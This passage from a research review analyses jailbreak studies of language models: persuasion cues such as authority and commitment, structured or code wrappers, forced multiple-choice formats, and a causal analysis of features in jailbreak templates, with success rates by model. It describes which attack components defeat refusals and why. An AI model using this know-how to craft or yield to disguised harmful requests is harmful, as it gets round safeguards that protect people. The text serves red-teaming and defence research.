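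Two people also graded a random sample of 70 conversations, and their grades correlated with the model's at about 0.73. Meincke and colleagues call this strong agreement, but with 70 conversations the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to above 0.8. A correlation also can't show whether the model is consistently too lenient, because grades that are all one level too high would still rise and fall with the human ones. Such leniency would affect both prompts in a pair, so it would distort the absolute rates more than the differences between them.

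The table gives the percentage of conversations with at least partial compliance, averaged over the three models and six substances.

| Principle | What the persuasive version changes | Control | Persuasive | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The model has already answered an easier, related request | 47 | 83 | +36 |
| Unity | A close relative asks, where the control has a stranger | 23 | 45 | +22 |
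| Social proof | Other students are said to want the same thing | 57 | 76 | +19 |
| Authority | A famous scientist asks, where the control has a stranger | 25 | 35 | +10 |
| Scarcity | Time is about to run out | 54 | 63 | +9 |
| Liking | The user praises the model's explanations | 19 | 26 | +7 |
| Reciprocity | The user has put more work into a favour | 24 | 31 | +7 |

Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. Even small increases could be significant because each combination compares 3,000 persuasive conversations with 3,000 controls, enough to detect a difference of about 2.5 percentage points. The repetitions measure the effect of these particular prompts precisely, but they cannot show how well a differently worded appeal to authority would work.

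### Role-play in the controls

In the published examples, the control prompts for authority, unity, liking and social proof all give the model the persona of a chemistry student, and those for authority and unity also include a short scene. These four comparisons therefore measure what a persuasive cue adds to a prompt that already contains these elements.

The control for commitment is the bare request, which got at least some help in 47 percent of conversations. If the published examples are typical of the full set, the authority prompt, at 35 percent, did worse than the bare request, as did the persuasive prompts for unity, liking and reciprocity. The famous scientist raised compliance relative to the stranger, but the student persona and the scene seem to have lowered it by more. A matched control measures what the authority cue contributes, but only a comparison with the bare request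 can show whether an attacker would gain from the whole prompt.

Some controls also contain mild persuasion. In both versions of the reciprocity pair, the user does the model a favour, and only the effort behind it differs, so the 7-point difference is the effect of a bigger favour. The social-proof control already mentions that university courses commonly cover the topic, which may explain why it reached 57 percent, the highest rate of any control. The scarcity control presents the request as data sent to software, an unusual format that could affect refusals on its own.

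### Commitment is a sequence of turns

Commitment had by far the largest effect, but it is not part of a template, which wraps a single request. The commitment prompt needs an earlier exchange in which the model has answered a similar request. The other six principles had an average effect of about 12 points.

It is also the least closely matched pair. Its control has a single turn, while the persuasive version adds a second turn, a page of related chemistry, and an example of the model complying. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) found that an extra turn is not enough to raise compliance. Jordan asked nine models, including the three that Meincke and colleagues tested, for a negative opinion about some kind of institution. When the models first answered a harmless factual question on the same topic, compliance fell in all nine, by an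 average of 17.8 percentage points. In GPT-5 mini, it fell from 46.0 to 11.5 percent.

Those were requests for opinions, so the result may not carry over exactly to chemistry, but it makes it unlikely that commitment works merely by starting a friendly conversation. The first answer probably has to be an example of the help the user wants next. On GPT-5 mini, according to Jordan, the commitment sequence raised the share of requests not refused from 32.7 to 65.8 percent.

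### Why the principles have no general ranking

Meincke and colleagues warn against using the table to rank the principles, because the effects varied substantially with how they worded each one. Compliance also varied between the controls, from 19 percent with the liking control to 57 percent with the social-proof control, even though the models, substances and student persona were the same. This 38-point gap between two prompts meant to be unpersuasive is larger than the effect of any principle.

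The effects also varied widely between cases. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, reports that for one substance the unity cue raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance from 6 to 66 percent, an increase nearly three times the cue's average effect.

The ranking of these principles varies by model. In *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025), authority was the most influential principle on Gemma and Phi-4 but the least influential on Llama 3. Scarcity ranked first across all the paper's models combined, but it added only 9 points in Meincke and colleagues' experiment. Reciprocity ranked at or near the bottom in both studies, though two studies are weak evidence for a general rule.

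A fairer comparison of principles would use several wordings of each. *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* does this for dangerous medical orders. It tests six kinds of pressure, including a superior's command and a claim that colleagues have already complied, with three paraphrases of each and a control without pressure.

### Requests near the borderline

Before the main experiment, Meincke and colleagues tested requests about every candidate substance without persuasion and kept only the substances that the models sometimes refused and sometimes helped with. This choice makes sense because a request that models always refuse or always answer leaves little or no room to measure a change in one direction. However, it also means that the 16-point difference may not hold for such requests.

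The selection does not bias the comparison between paired prompts, since the researchers measured the controls afresh in the main experiment. But it concentrates the test on cases where the decision was already close, and these are the cases where a small push changes the most answers. Persuasion multiplied the odds of getting some help by

$$\frac{0.513/0.487}{0.353/0.647} \approx 1.9.$$

If it multiplied the odds by the same factor for a request that models answer 1 percent of the time, compliance would rise only to about 1.9 percent. Whether the factor stays the same for firmly refused requests is unknown. The increase appeared across all six substances, whose starting rates varied widely, but none of those rates was near 0 or 100 percent.

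An earlier pilot on GPT-4o shows how much the selection matters. Meincke and colleagues tested seven principles on seven requests, for a total of 49 combinations. The model always complied without persuasion in 12 of them and never complied, with or without persuasion, in 10. In the remaining 27, persuasion raised compliance from 23 to 33 percent. Averaged over all 49 combinations, the increase was at most about 6 points.

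### A much larger effect on an older model

The GPT-4o pilot is part of a preliminary study. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested the seven principles mainly on GPT-4o mini, a smaller model that does not reason before answering. It used two requests, one to insult the user and one to explain how to make a regulated drug, with 1,000 conversations for each version of each prompt and a judge that gave only yes-or-no verdicts. Persuasion raised average compliance from about 33 to 72 percent, but the increase was uneven, as the table shows.

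| Principle | Insult, control | Insult, persuasive | Drug, control | Drug, persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 31.9 | 72.4 | 4.7 | 95.2 |
| Commitment | 18.8 | 100.0 | 0.7 | 100.0 |
| Liking | 28.3 | 49.6 | 99.9 | 99.6 |
| Reciprocity | 12.2 | 22.5 | 85.4 | 92.3 |
| Scarcity | 13.2 | 85.1 | 47.9 | 77.0 |
| Social proof | 90.4 | 95.8 | 1.0 | 17.5 |
| Unity | 2.1 | 46.5 | 29.6 | 54.2 |

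Authority added about 65 points in 2025, averaged over the two requests, compared with 10 in 2026. The newer models are probably more resistant, as Meincke and colleagues believe, but the prompts had also changed. In the 2025 prompts, the user claimed that someone had promised the model would help. That person was a famous AI developer in the persuasive version and someone with no knowledge of AI in the control.

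The 2025 control therefore leaves out the credential and also gives the model a reason to discount the promise. The persuasive version combines fame with apparent permission from an expert on AI. This is close to impersonating the authority behind the system, a tactic that researchers have since tried on frontier models. In 2026, the famous scientist only asks a question. The fall from 65 to 10 points can't be attributed to this difference in the claim alone, because the models, requests and scoring also differed.

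GPT-4o mini was very sensitive to incidental wording in the controls for the drug request. It answered the bare request, the control for commitment, 0.7 percent of the time, and the control for liking 99.9 percent of the time. The liking control was supposed to contain no persuasion, but it praised human beings, asked politely for a favour and announced a chemistry question. Only the persuasive version praised the model, and compliance had almost no room left to rise. The 99-point gap between the two controls is about as large as the biggest effect of any persuasive prompt in the study, and the experiment cannot show which phrases in the liking control produced it.

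When Meincke and colleagues extended the test to three more insults and two more drugs, the average effect was 28 points. This is a better estimate for GPT-4o mini than the original 39 points, which came from two requests, and it is still well above the result for the three newer models.

### Learned deference

Meincke and colleagues favour a two-part explanation of why persuasion works on models, though they don't claim to know the cause. In the text a model learns from, people defer to experts, return favours and treat relatives more leniently than strangers, so words of agreement often follow such cues. Human feedback then rewards answers that people find polite and cooperative, which may reinforce this pattern. On this account, a persuasive cue makes a compliant answer more probable in much the same way as a compliant opening does, because text that begins this way usually continues with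 agreement.

Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that citing a survey of people makes a model more likely to follow an instruction, whereas citing a survey of AI systems has no effect. This fits the explanation that models learn these responses from human writing, which seldom shows anyone following the example of an AI. But the finding about AI systems cannot hold for every model, because the 2025 social-proof prompt for insults cited how many other language models had complied, and a high figure raised compliance from 90.4 to 95.8 percent.

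Simulated conversations provide some support for the idea that models defer to authority. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026), one model-driven agent asked another for something unsafe, and the second complied more often when the first had higher status. The test set includes requests as mild as a dirty joke, so the result is weak evidence of how models respond to seriously harmful requests.

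Meincke and colleagues also infer that the susceptibility lies below the level of explicit reasoning, because reasoning models still showed it. Their experiment had no condition with reasoning switched off, so it cannot show how much reasoning helps. Reasoning evidently helps sometimes, because during testing the models occasionally identified flattery as manipulation in their reasoning, and compliance then fell steeply, according to Dolan's interview. The researchers responded by making some cues subtler, such as by placing the time limit in a long list of technical details. The 16 points were therefore measured with cues that the researchers had adapted to avoid detection, and cruder versions might backfire.

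### A credential as evidence of a legitimate purpose

A model might also respond to a credential for a sensible reason, since its developer may want it to answer a pharmacist's question about dangerous doses but be more careful when an anonymous user asks the same thing. If so, an authority claim works by making a legitimate purpose seem more likely, and the weakness is that the model cannot check the claim.

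Several of the seven principles carry this kind of information. A scientist or a relative may seem safer to answer than a stranger, and if many students ask a question, the answer is probably easy to find elsewhere. Praise, a favour and a deadline reveal almost nothing about the user's intent. In the 2026 results, authority, unity and social proof raised compliance by an average of 17 points, while liking, reciprocity and scarcity raised it by about 8. These results fit the idea that apparent purpose explains part of the effect and something else, perhaps learned deference, explains the rest. But each principle had only one set of wordings, so the difference could also come from the phrasing.

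The 2025 authority prompt fits this account less well. A famous AI developer's assurance raised compliance with a request about making a drug by 90 points, even though it has no bearing on whether the user has a good reason to make the drug. The model may have treated the developer as having the authority to give permission. An assurance from someone famous in an unrelated field, such as music, would be a useful further test, because that person would have neither that authority nor the relevant expertise.

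Claiming real credentials can even increase refusals. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) prefaced harmless requests that touched on crime or violence with claims such as being a defence lawyer or counsel to a supreme court. They tested four open models of up to about 8 billion parameters. Refusals rose significantly on Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and Apertus, while Qwen3 rarely refused in any condition. Claiming to work for the supreme court generally produced more refusals than claiming to be a lawyer. On Gemma and Apertus, both legal roles produced more refusals than an explicit instruction to ignore content restrictions.

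The effect also appeared with real documents. When Llama 3.1 was asked to extract information from English-language paragraphs of Swiss criminal judgments, the supreme-court claim raised its refusal rate from 18.8 to 69.0 percent. A model that took the claim as evidence of a legitimate purpose should have refused less. Kucherenko and colleagues suggest that the models are already close to refusing these requests, and that the claim is enough to make them refuse. Legal vocabulary could also act as one of the refusal cues that Xue and colleagues traced to training data. The experiment compared the claims only with prompts that had no introduction, so it lacked a control with a neutral sentence of the same length. Kucherenko and colleagues cite a similar finding in cybersecurity, where explicit authorisation also increased refusals.

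Stating a better purpose outright does not necessarily help either. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) tested rewritten requests on eight models. In 13 rewrites, changing the stated goal from misleading others to improving a document lowered the refusal rate only from 44.2 to 41 percent, with an interval from a 9.6-point fall to a 5.8-point rise. The models still recognised at least 94 percent of all the rewritten requests as misconduct, so the innocent goal did little to hide what the user wanted. The coaching requests in *DeflectBench*, which models refused much less often, were easier to read as innocent.

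### Continuing an earlier answer

Jordan proposes that commitment works because a model tends to continue the policy that its previous turn established. If it has just explained how to make one substance, explaining how to make a related one is consistent with that answer. Human consistency may look similar from outside, but this explanation doesn't require deference, apparent purpose or a social motive. It requires only that the model's earlier words strongly influence what it writes next.

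Jordan's main experiment tested the door-in-the-face, a technique long studied in psychology, in which someone makes an excessive request, is refused, and then asks for less. If models had absorbed human responses to persuasion in general, the technique should have worked on them broadly. It raised compliance from 29.3 to 65.8 percent on Claude Opus 5 but lowered it from 24.7 to 1.7 percent on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meincke and colleagues had found three other models responsive to all seven principles. Of these, the technique made no significant difference to GPT-5 mini or Gemini 3 Flash and lowered compliance on Claude Haiku 4.5 by 16 percentage points.

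## Output format and structured wrappers

In the factorial experiment, removing the response instructions from a role-play wrapper reduced harmful compliance about as much as removing the scenario. Other wrappers require a much more structured answer, and some also write the request in a formal notation such as code. Results with these wrappers suggest that format can matter more than the scenario, though most of the studies change the format and something else at the same time.

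### Thirty published attacks on ten models

Fang and colleagues used AI agents to rebuild 30 published attacks as programs. They ran every attack on the same ten models, with AdvBench requests and GPT-4o as the only judge. This shared setup removes much of the variation that makes success rates from different papers hard to compare. They call the way an attack packages a request its carrier, and sort carriers into five classes.

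| Carrier | How it packages the request | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistic reframing | Rewords it in ordinary language, for example in the past tense | 3 |
| Contextual wrapper | Places it in a story, a role or a document to analyse | 11 |
| Formal wrapper | Writes it as code, a database query, an equation or a structured document | 3 |
| Obfuscation | Disguises it so that the model has to reconstruct it | 11 |
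| Mixture | Selects or combines several kinds of disguise | 2 |

Formal wrappers had the highest average success rate, 66.0 percent, followed by contextual wrappers with 60.1 percent. Reframing had the lowest, 39.3 percent.

The lead of formal wrappers over contextual ones is fragile because it rests on three attacks. If one of them had averaged 18 points lower, the lead would have disappeared. The rebuilt attacks' success rates also differed from the published ones by an average of 5.7 points in either direction, which is about the size of the lead. However, formal wrappers did slightly better with less searching. None of the three formal attacks searches for a better prompt, while five of the 11 contextual attacks keep revising the prompt in response to the target's answers.

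Attack success rates varied far more between models than between attack classes. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the least resistant, with an average success rate of 78.8 percent across all 30 attacks and at least 50 percent for each. GPT-4o and Qwen3-14B averaged 74.5 and 71.4 percent. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was the most resistant, averaging 9.1 percent. Half of the attacks never worked on it, but one obfuscation attack succeeded 82 percent of the time and one contextual wrapper 51 percent.

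The ranking of the classes also varied by model. On GPT-5.1, formal wrappers succeeded 65.2 percent of the time and obfuscation 26.0 percent. On GPT-OSS-120B, formal wrappers succeeded 2.1 percent of the time. Fang and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that companies train commercial assistants to handle code and specifications reliably, which makes those assistants more vulnerable to formal wrappers, while OpenAI could make a research model more cautious.

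The class averages also cannot show whether the format of the answer matters more than the story. The formal class covers how the request is written, and the contextual wrapper that worked on GPT-OSS-120B often demands an answer in JSON as well. Separating the two effects requires testing the parts of a single wrapper individually.

### Removing the structure from one wrapper

*BreakFun* (Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas, 2025) tested a wrapper that combines an innocent framing, a structured format that the model has to fill in, and a long reasoning task meant to distract it. The complete wrapper succeeded on an average of 89 percent of requests across 13 models. The ablation used the open models Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3 12B. An answer counted as a success only if it contained specific details that somebody could act on.

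| Version of the wrapper | Average ASR (%) | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 94 | |
| Structured format removed | 35 | 59 |
| Format kept, labels made neutral | 66 | 28 |
| Reasoning distraction removed | 72 | 22 |
| Innocent framing removed | 86 | 8 |

Removing the format reduced attack success far more than removing any other component. Removing the framing reduced it only slightly, but that is weak evidence about stories because this framing only gives an innocent reason for asking. A full fictional scene might have contributed more.

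The format's labels also carry meaning, so the 59 points do not measure form alone. With neutral labels, the models often still filled in the format, but with harmless content. A general-purpose version, not adapted to each kind of harm, reached 74 percent. With this version, the models still gave instructions rather than refusing, but the instructions were less explicit and fewer met the standard for success. The measured effect therefore comes partly from preventing refusals and partly from making answers more useful to an attacker.

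### Why the losses are not shares

The four losses add up to 117 points, but the complete wrapper can have raised the success rate by at most 94. The sum is higher partly because it includes the loss from removing the labels twice. Removing the format also removes its labels, so the 59-point loss for the format already includes the 28-point loss for the labels. Removing the rest of the structure accounts for the remaining $66 - 35 = 31$ points.

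Without the double counting, the losses add up to $59 + 22 + 8 = 89$ points. The whole wrapper's effect is $94 - b$ points, where $b$ is the success rate of the bare requests. Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas do not report $b$ for these models. If $b$ is above 5 percent, the three losses again add up to more than the whole effect.

Even if the sum of the losses happened to match, the losses would not be shares, because adding them counts joint successes more than once, as with the retired baker and the radio play. A success that needs all three components is counted three times. Shapley values cannot be calculated from the experiment either, because it covers only four of the eight possible combinations.

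Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas limit their claim to how models reason about code and do not extend it to structured formats in general. Their comparison with an older code-based attack supports this caution. GPT-OSS-20B gave harmful answers to 96 percent of requests in their wrapper but to only 8 or 9 percent in each of three versions of the older one. Resistance to one formal wrapper is thus a poor guide to resistance to another, so the low score of GPT-OSS-120B is limited evidence that it would resist other wrappers.

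### Changing how the prompt asks for the answer

*CodeAttack* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2024), the older attack, tests the effect of the answer's form more directly. It writes the request as code in both conditions and changes only how the prompt asks for the answer, either with a plain instruction or with an empty structure for the model to fill. The table gives success rates on 50 AdvBench requests.

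| Model | Plain instruction (%) | Structure to fill (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 82 | 90 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 6 | 12 |
| Claude Instant 1 | 42 | 92 |
| Claude 2 | 10 | 24 |

The structure raised success on all four models, but only the increase on Claude Instant was large. The other increases were three to seven requests out of 50, so chance could account for much of them.

Even an ordinary request for a list can have some effect. Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, took 2,134 harmful requests from seven public test sets and deleted phrases such as "create a list of". Of 36 models, 32 gave more harmful answers when the phrase was present. However, the deletion often leaves a topic instead of a request. In the bakery example, "create a list of the ingredients in the gingerbread" would become "the ingredients in the gingerbread". A model might respond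 harmlessly to a bare topic because it has no instruction to follow. Xiao and colleagues also found the effect in a controlled experiment with artificial style phrases, so this is less likely to be the whole explanation.

### Three explanations and their predictions

Developers train models heavily to follow formats, because software that uses a model's output breaks when the format is wrong. A format instruction may therefore compete with the training to refuse. Alternatively, safety training may contain so little structured text that refusals do not extend to it, a case of mismatched generalization. Or the format may have no natural place for a refusal, so the model would have to break the format to refuse, much as it would have to reverse course after a compliant opening.

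These explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different results when an experimenter changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Format-following is trained hard | Structured text is rare in safety data | No place for a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on more harmless requests in the format | Attack success rises | Little change | Little change |
| Use an invented format and explain it in the prompt | Attack success falls | It stays high | It stays high |
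| Add a place for declining | Little change | Little change | Attack success falls |
| Ask only whether the request is harmful | The format matters little | The format still hides harm | The format matters little |

Adding refusals in the same format to the safety training is a less useful test because it should reduce attack success whichever explanation is right, as with the past-tense requests.

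### Evidence from training

For the first change in the table, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 harmless requests in one style. Training on list requests raised attack success on harmful list requests by 28 percentage points, and training on poem requests raised it on harmful poem requests by 39. Any fine-tuning can weaken refusals, but in a smaller experiment the increase was largest when the harmful requests matched the training style. The phrases that raised attack success were also more common in the public training data of the OLMo models. Both results support the idea that learning to follow a format weakens refusal of harmful requests in that format.

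Adding just 50 refusals in the matching style removed the whole increase for both lists and poems. Adding 50 refusals in varied styles removed it for lists but left an increase of 17 points for poems. Refusal plausibly depends on the balance of compliance and refusals a model has seen in a given style. Heavy format training and a shortage of structured refusals would both shift that balance toward compliance, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

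Ren and colleagues use programming languages as evidence that rarer wrappers succeed more often. Rewriting their wrapper from Python into Go, which is much rarer in public code collections, raised its success from 24 to 74 percent on Claude 2 and from 12 to 40 percent on GPT-4. But the C++ version reached 72 percent on Claude 2, even though C++ is common in those collections. A language's rarity in code collections may also not match its rarity in safety training, which might contain little code in any language.

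In another test, they added unrelated, harmless code to the prompt, and success rose from 32 to 42 percent on GPT-4 and from 36 to 54 percent on Claude 2. They attribute this to a learned tendency to complete code, though the increases represent only five and nine more requests out of 50.

### Evidence from structured input

Structure in a prompt can weaken refusal even when the prompt does not prescribe the form of a harmful answer. *Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents, which receive descriptions of the software tools they can use, usually in a fixed data format. Llama-3.1-8B refused 58 percent of harmful requests as a plain chatbot and 3 percent of the same requests as an agent.

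To find the cause, Pan and colleagues measured how well an internal refusal signal distinguished harmful from harmless requests, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The full agent prompt lowered the score from 0.93 to 0.74, mostly because of the tool descriptions. Rewriting the descriptions as plain text raised it to 0.89. Keeping the format but replacing the words with nonsense left it at 0.78. Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B showed the same pattern, and a longer prompt without tools had little effect. The researchers suggest that training on tool use turns the format into a cue to act.

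This result can be reconciled with the BreakFun ablation, where neutral labels lowered attack success by 28 points, if the structure weakens the refusal and the labels determine whether the content that follows is harmful. The models that filled a neutrally labelled format with harmless content fit this explanation.

Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas also tested whether structure makes harm harder to recognise. They asked three small models to judge whether wrapped requests were harmful, a task with nothing to fill in and no need to refuse. The models caught 50 to 70 percent of the harmful requests. They caught 87 to 100 percent when they first had to copy out all the readable text, and 61 to 77 percent when they followed the same reasoning steps without the copying. The models could evidently recognise the harm in plain text but often missed it inside the structure. A gap in safety training can explain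 this result, but the lack of a place to refuse cannot.

### Evidence from adding a way out

In *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) turned 300 harmful requests into multiple-choice questions in which every option was harmful. On the Chinese versions, attack success on GPT-4o rose from 1 percent for the open question to 31 percent when the model had to choose and explain. They then added a refusal option to the English versions.

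| Model | Only harmful options (%) | With an option to refuse (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.3 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 34.3 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.0 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.7 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.0 | 64.7 |

For most of these models, the result seems to strongly support the idea that forms leave no room for refusal, although an option to refuse also reminds the model that refusing is allowed. A safety instruction in the system message, with no extra option, cut GPT-4o's rate to the same 1.3 percent, so a reminder alone can be enough. An option such as "none of these" would test the idea better because it offers a way out without mentioning refusal. Llama chose the refusal option only 2 percent of the time and refused in its own words 33 percent of the time.

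A small experiment shows that a model can learn to refuse even when the output format has no designated place for a refusal. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 210 refusals of harmful multiple-choice questions and 210 answers to harmless ones. Attack success on 60 new harmful questions fell from 65 percent to zero, and the model refused none of 60 harmless questions. When they had earlier trained it without the harmless examples, it refused harmless questions too, which suggests that it had learned to refuse the format itself.

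*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) has a cleaner design for testing the effect of an option not to answer, though it studies invented answers rather than harmful ones. Usman asked 13 models questions that the supplied text could not answer, such as what people had said in replies that were not shown. The models answered in prose, in a form that accepted "insufficient evidence", or in a form that required an answer. GPT-5.5 invented an answer 2 percent of the time in prose, never in the form that accepted "insufficient evidence", and every time in the form that required an answer.

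In another test, GPT-5.5 invented a customer's mood in all 20 trials when it had to choose from a fixed list. When the form had a field for a quotation, it never invented one and wrote that none was available. This fits the idea that a form makes a model less honest only when the model has no way to enter an honest answer.

The explanation fails for other models. Nine small open models invented answers 60 to 100 percent of the time even when the form allowed them not to answer. In all 40 trials with a form that required an answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned the form and explained in prose why it could not fill it in.

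An experiment could use the same three conditions with harmful requests, and include harmless requests in each to check that the model can still use the form. Repeating it in an invented format would help separate the other two explanations. If a model still complied more often in an unfamiliar format that gave it a place to refuse, neither training on that format nor the lack of a place to refuse could easily explain the result. A gap in the safety data would then be the most likely cause.

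## A search for causes among 37 features of prompts

The studies of output format changed one wrapper at a time. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense*, instead took 100 finished templates, labelled 37 features of the prompts, and used an algorithm to infer which features cause harmful answers. Their list includes the number of steps in the task and the amount of background information, which other component studies rarely isolate. But the algorithm infers causes from patterns in existing prompts, and the evidence that these features are causes is weak.

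### The prompts and their labels

The templates, some public and some written for the study, fall into three families. Encryption templates disguise the request or change its language. Hijacking templates redirect the task, dictate wording or assert falsehoods. Setting templates supply a persona or scenario. Pan and colleagues put each of 50 harmful requests into every template and sent the resulting 5,000 prompts to seven models, for a total of 35,000 attempts. The models, released between August 2023 and October 2024, were Baichuan2-13B, Llama 3 8B, GLM4-9B, GPT-4o and three sizes of Qwen.

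Because every template met the same requests and models, none can look strong merely because people used it on easier requests.

Of the 37 features, 27 describe the three families at increasing levels of detail, and the other ten describe properties of the whole prompt, such as its length, difficulty and tone. Programs computed features such as length and variety of vocabulary. GPT-4o labelled those that need interpretation, such as whether a persona has idealised good qualities.

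A language model gave each answer one or more of five labels: harmful, warning, refusal, positive guidance or neutral. The harmful label is broad. It covers "inappropriate elements", and the labelling model had instructions to apply Chinese law and values and to be sensitive to Chinese political parties and figures. In one published example, the harmful answer is a rude remark about a pop singer. Many answers labelled harmful may therefore not amount to harmful compliance.

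### How an algorithm infers arrows

Causal discovery is the attempt to work out from data which variables affect which, often without an experiment. The result is usually a directed acyclic graph, in which each variable is a point, each arrow runs from a cause to an effect, and no path along the arrows leads back to where it started. In *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019), an arrow from $X$ to $Y$ means that in an experiment that held everything else in the graph fixed, forcing $X$ to vary would change $Y$, but forcing $Y$ to vary would not change $X$.

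The classical PC algorithm starts by linking every pair of variables, then removes the link between any two that are independent, either overall or among cases with the same values of other variables. For example, if radio-play templates for the gingerbread recipe succeed only because they are long, the radio-play format and success are associated overall but not among templates of equal length, so PC removes the direct link between them.

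Causal directions are harder to find. The graphs $A \to B \to C$, $A \leftarrow B \leftarrow C$ and $A \leftarrow B \to C$ all imply that $A$ and $C$ are independent once $B$ is known, so independence tests cannot distinguish them. DirectLiNGAM, another classical algorithm, finds directions by assuming that effects are linear and that random variation does not follow a bell curve. Under those assumptions, the errors from predicting an effect from its cause are independent of the cause, but the errors from predicting the cause from its effect are not independent of the effect. However, 33 of the 37 features are categorical, mostly yes or no, and Glymour and colleagues warn that directions are generally difficult to recover from variables with few values.

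Pan and colleagues' own system, Causal Analyst, combines a language model's encoding of the prompt with the feature labels and passes the result to a neural network that learns the graph. The network, DAG-GNN, builds on an earlier method, NOTEARS, which treats the graph as a matrix $A$ of arrow strengths. For $m$ variables, NOTEARS rules out cycles with the equation

$$\operatorname{tr}\bigl(e^{A \circ A}\bigr) - m = 0,$$

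where $A \circ A$ squares every entry. The powers of this matrix add up the strengths of routes through the graph, and their diagonals contain the routes that return to their starting point. The left-hand side is zero only if there are none. An optimiser can then adjust all the arrows together instead of searching through separate graphs, and a threshold removes the weak ones.

*Unsuitability of NOTEARS for Causal Graph Discovery* (Kaiser and Sipos, 2021) showed that changing the units of some variables, for example from metres to centimetres, can greatly alter the graph NOTEARS produces. This may not fully apply to DAG-GNN, which is a different method, but a test with rescaled features would have been useful because the features mix counts with yes-or-no labels.

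### Assumptions built into the graph

*Causal discovery methods in psychological research* describes a standard option to forbid or force particular arrows in advance. Within a family of features, Pan and colleagues allowed arrows only from general features to more specific ones. They forbade arrows between families and placed the whole-prompt features and the responses downstream of everything else. The 37 features and five responses give a matrix with $42 \times 42 = 1{,}764$ entries, and these rules leave 628 of them.

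| Method | Arrows | Share of the 628 allowed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PC | 174 | 28 |
| Causal Analyst | 213 | 34 |
| DirectLiNGAM | 381 | 61 |

The Causal Analyst graph contains all 174 arrows in the PC graph, and the DirectLiNGAM graph contains every arrow in both. Pan and colleagues regard the Causal Analyst graph's 213 arrows as the best balance between too few and too many. But nobody knows the true graph, so a count between the other two is not evidence of accuracy. The 174 arrows found by all three methods have slightly better support, though the methods used the same prompts and rules and could share the same errors.

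Arrows from a prompt's features to the response must point the right way, since the prompt comes first. Arrows between features are harder to interpret. A template belongs to the encryption family because it does something such as scrambling characters, so the family does not cause the scrambling. Pan and colleagues highlight a path from encryption through varied vocabulary and background information to a harmful answer, but the first three are all properties of the same prompt, and using more varied words does not generate background information.

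### The features named as causes

For each response, the paper lists five direct causes.

| Response | Direct causes listed |
|---|---|
| Harmful | Encryption, positive character, background task, task steps, background information |
| Warning | Encryption, positive character, background task, task steps, background information |
| Refusal | Encryption, direct rephrasing, positive character, background task, background information |
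| Guidance | Character scrambling, positive character, background task, task steps, presence of a question |
| Neutral | Character encryption, direct rephrasing, demand for an opposite response, background task, task steps |

A positive character is a persona with idealised qualities, and a background task sets implicit conditions for the scene. Task steps are the separate procedures the prompt asks for, and background information is the amount of additional context. The paper's text names character scrambling as a direct cause of harmful answers, but its table lists it only under guidance. The table shows only the top five causes for each type of response, so scrambling may have ranked lower for harmful answers.

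The lists differ little between responses. Harmful answers and warnings have the same five causes, and refusals share four of them. This is less surprising because Pan and colleagues ranked the causes by how often they occur with the response, not by the size of their effect. A feature that appears in most templates will rank high for every response, just as role-play dominated both the successes and the failures among shared templates.

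The table also doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the chance of a response. A positive character could count as a cause even if it makes harmful answers less likely. That effect would agree with Qin and colleagues' experiment, in which virtuous characters lowered attack success on both models.

The BreakFun ablation is better evidence about task steps, because removing BreakFun's long reasoning task lowered attack success. However, including that task is different from simply increasing the number of steps.

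Evidence on background information is mixed. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) reports that the refusal rates of AI agents shift unpredictably with the length, type and position of the surrounding text. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) finds that most models still refuse explicit harmful requests in long contexts. These results suggest that more background does not weaken refusals in general. They do not rule out an effect of a few extra sentences, because the contexts can run to tens of thousands of tokens, whereas prompts in one of Pan and colleagues' tests averaged about 137.

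### Why 35,000 attempts are fewer than they seem

Most of the features belong to the template, so the 350 attempts with each template share nearly all their feature values. The study has at most about 100 distinct combinations to compare, but 37 features have 666 possible pairwise interactions. Features also tend to occur together. A template with a persona often has more background, instructions and words than one without, and only templates that break this pattern can help separate the features' effects.

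PC's guarantees require independent observations. If the algorithm treats 35,000 attempts as independent, a correlation of about 0.01 passes its 5 percent significance test. With 100 independent templates, the correlation would have to be about 0.2. Accidental differences between a few templates could therefore produce arrows in the causal graph.

One remedy is to give each prompt its own baseline in a regression, as *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) does. It still found large differences between prompts after adjusting for the attack strategy, the model and other factors. The baselines had a standard deviation of 1.92 on the log-odds scale, so a prompt one standard deviation above average had $e^{1.92} \approx 6.8$ times an average prompt's odds of success. Without such baselines, an analysis can wrongly attribute differences between individual prompts to their labelled features.

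PC also assumes that no unmeasured factor affects two of the variables. A skilled template writer might add more task steps and choose more persuasive wording. If none of the 37 features captures the wording, PC will attribute its effect to the task steps.

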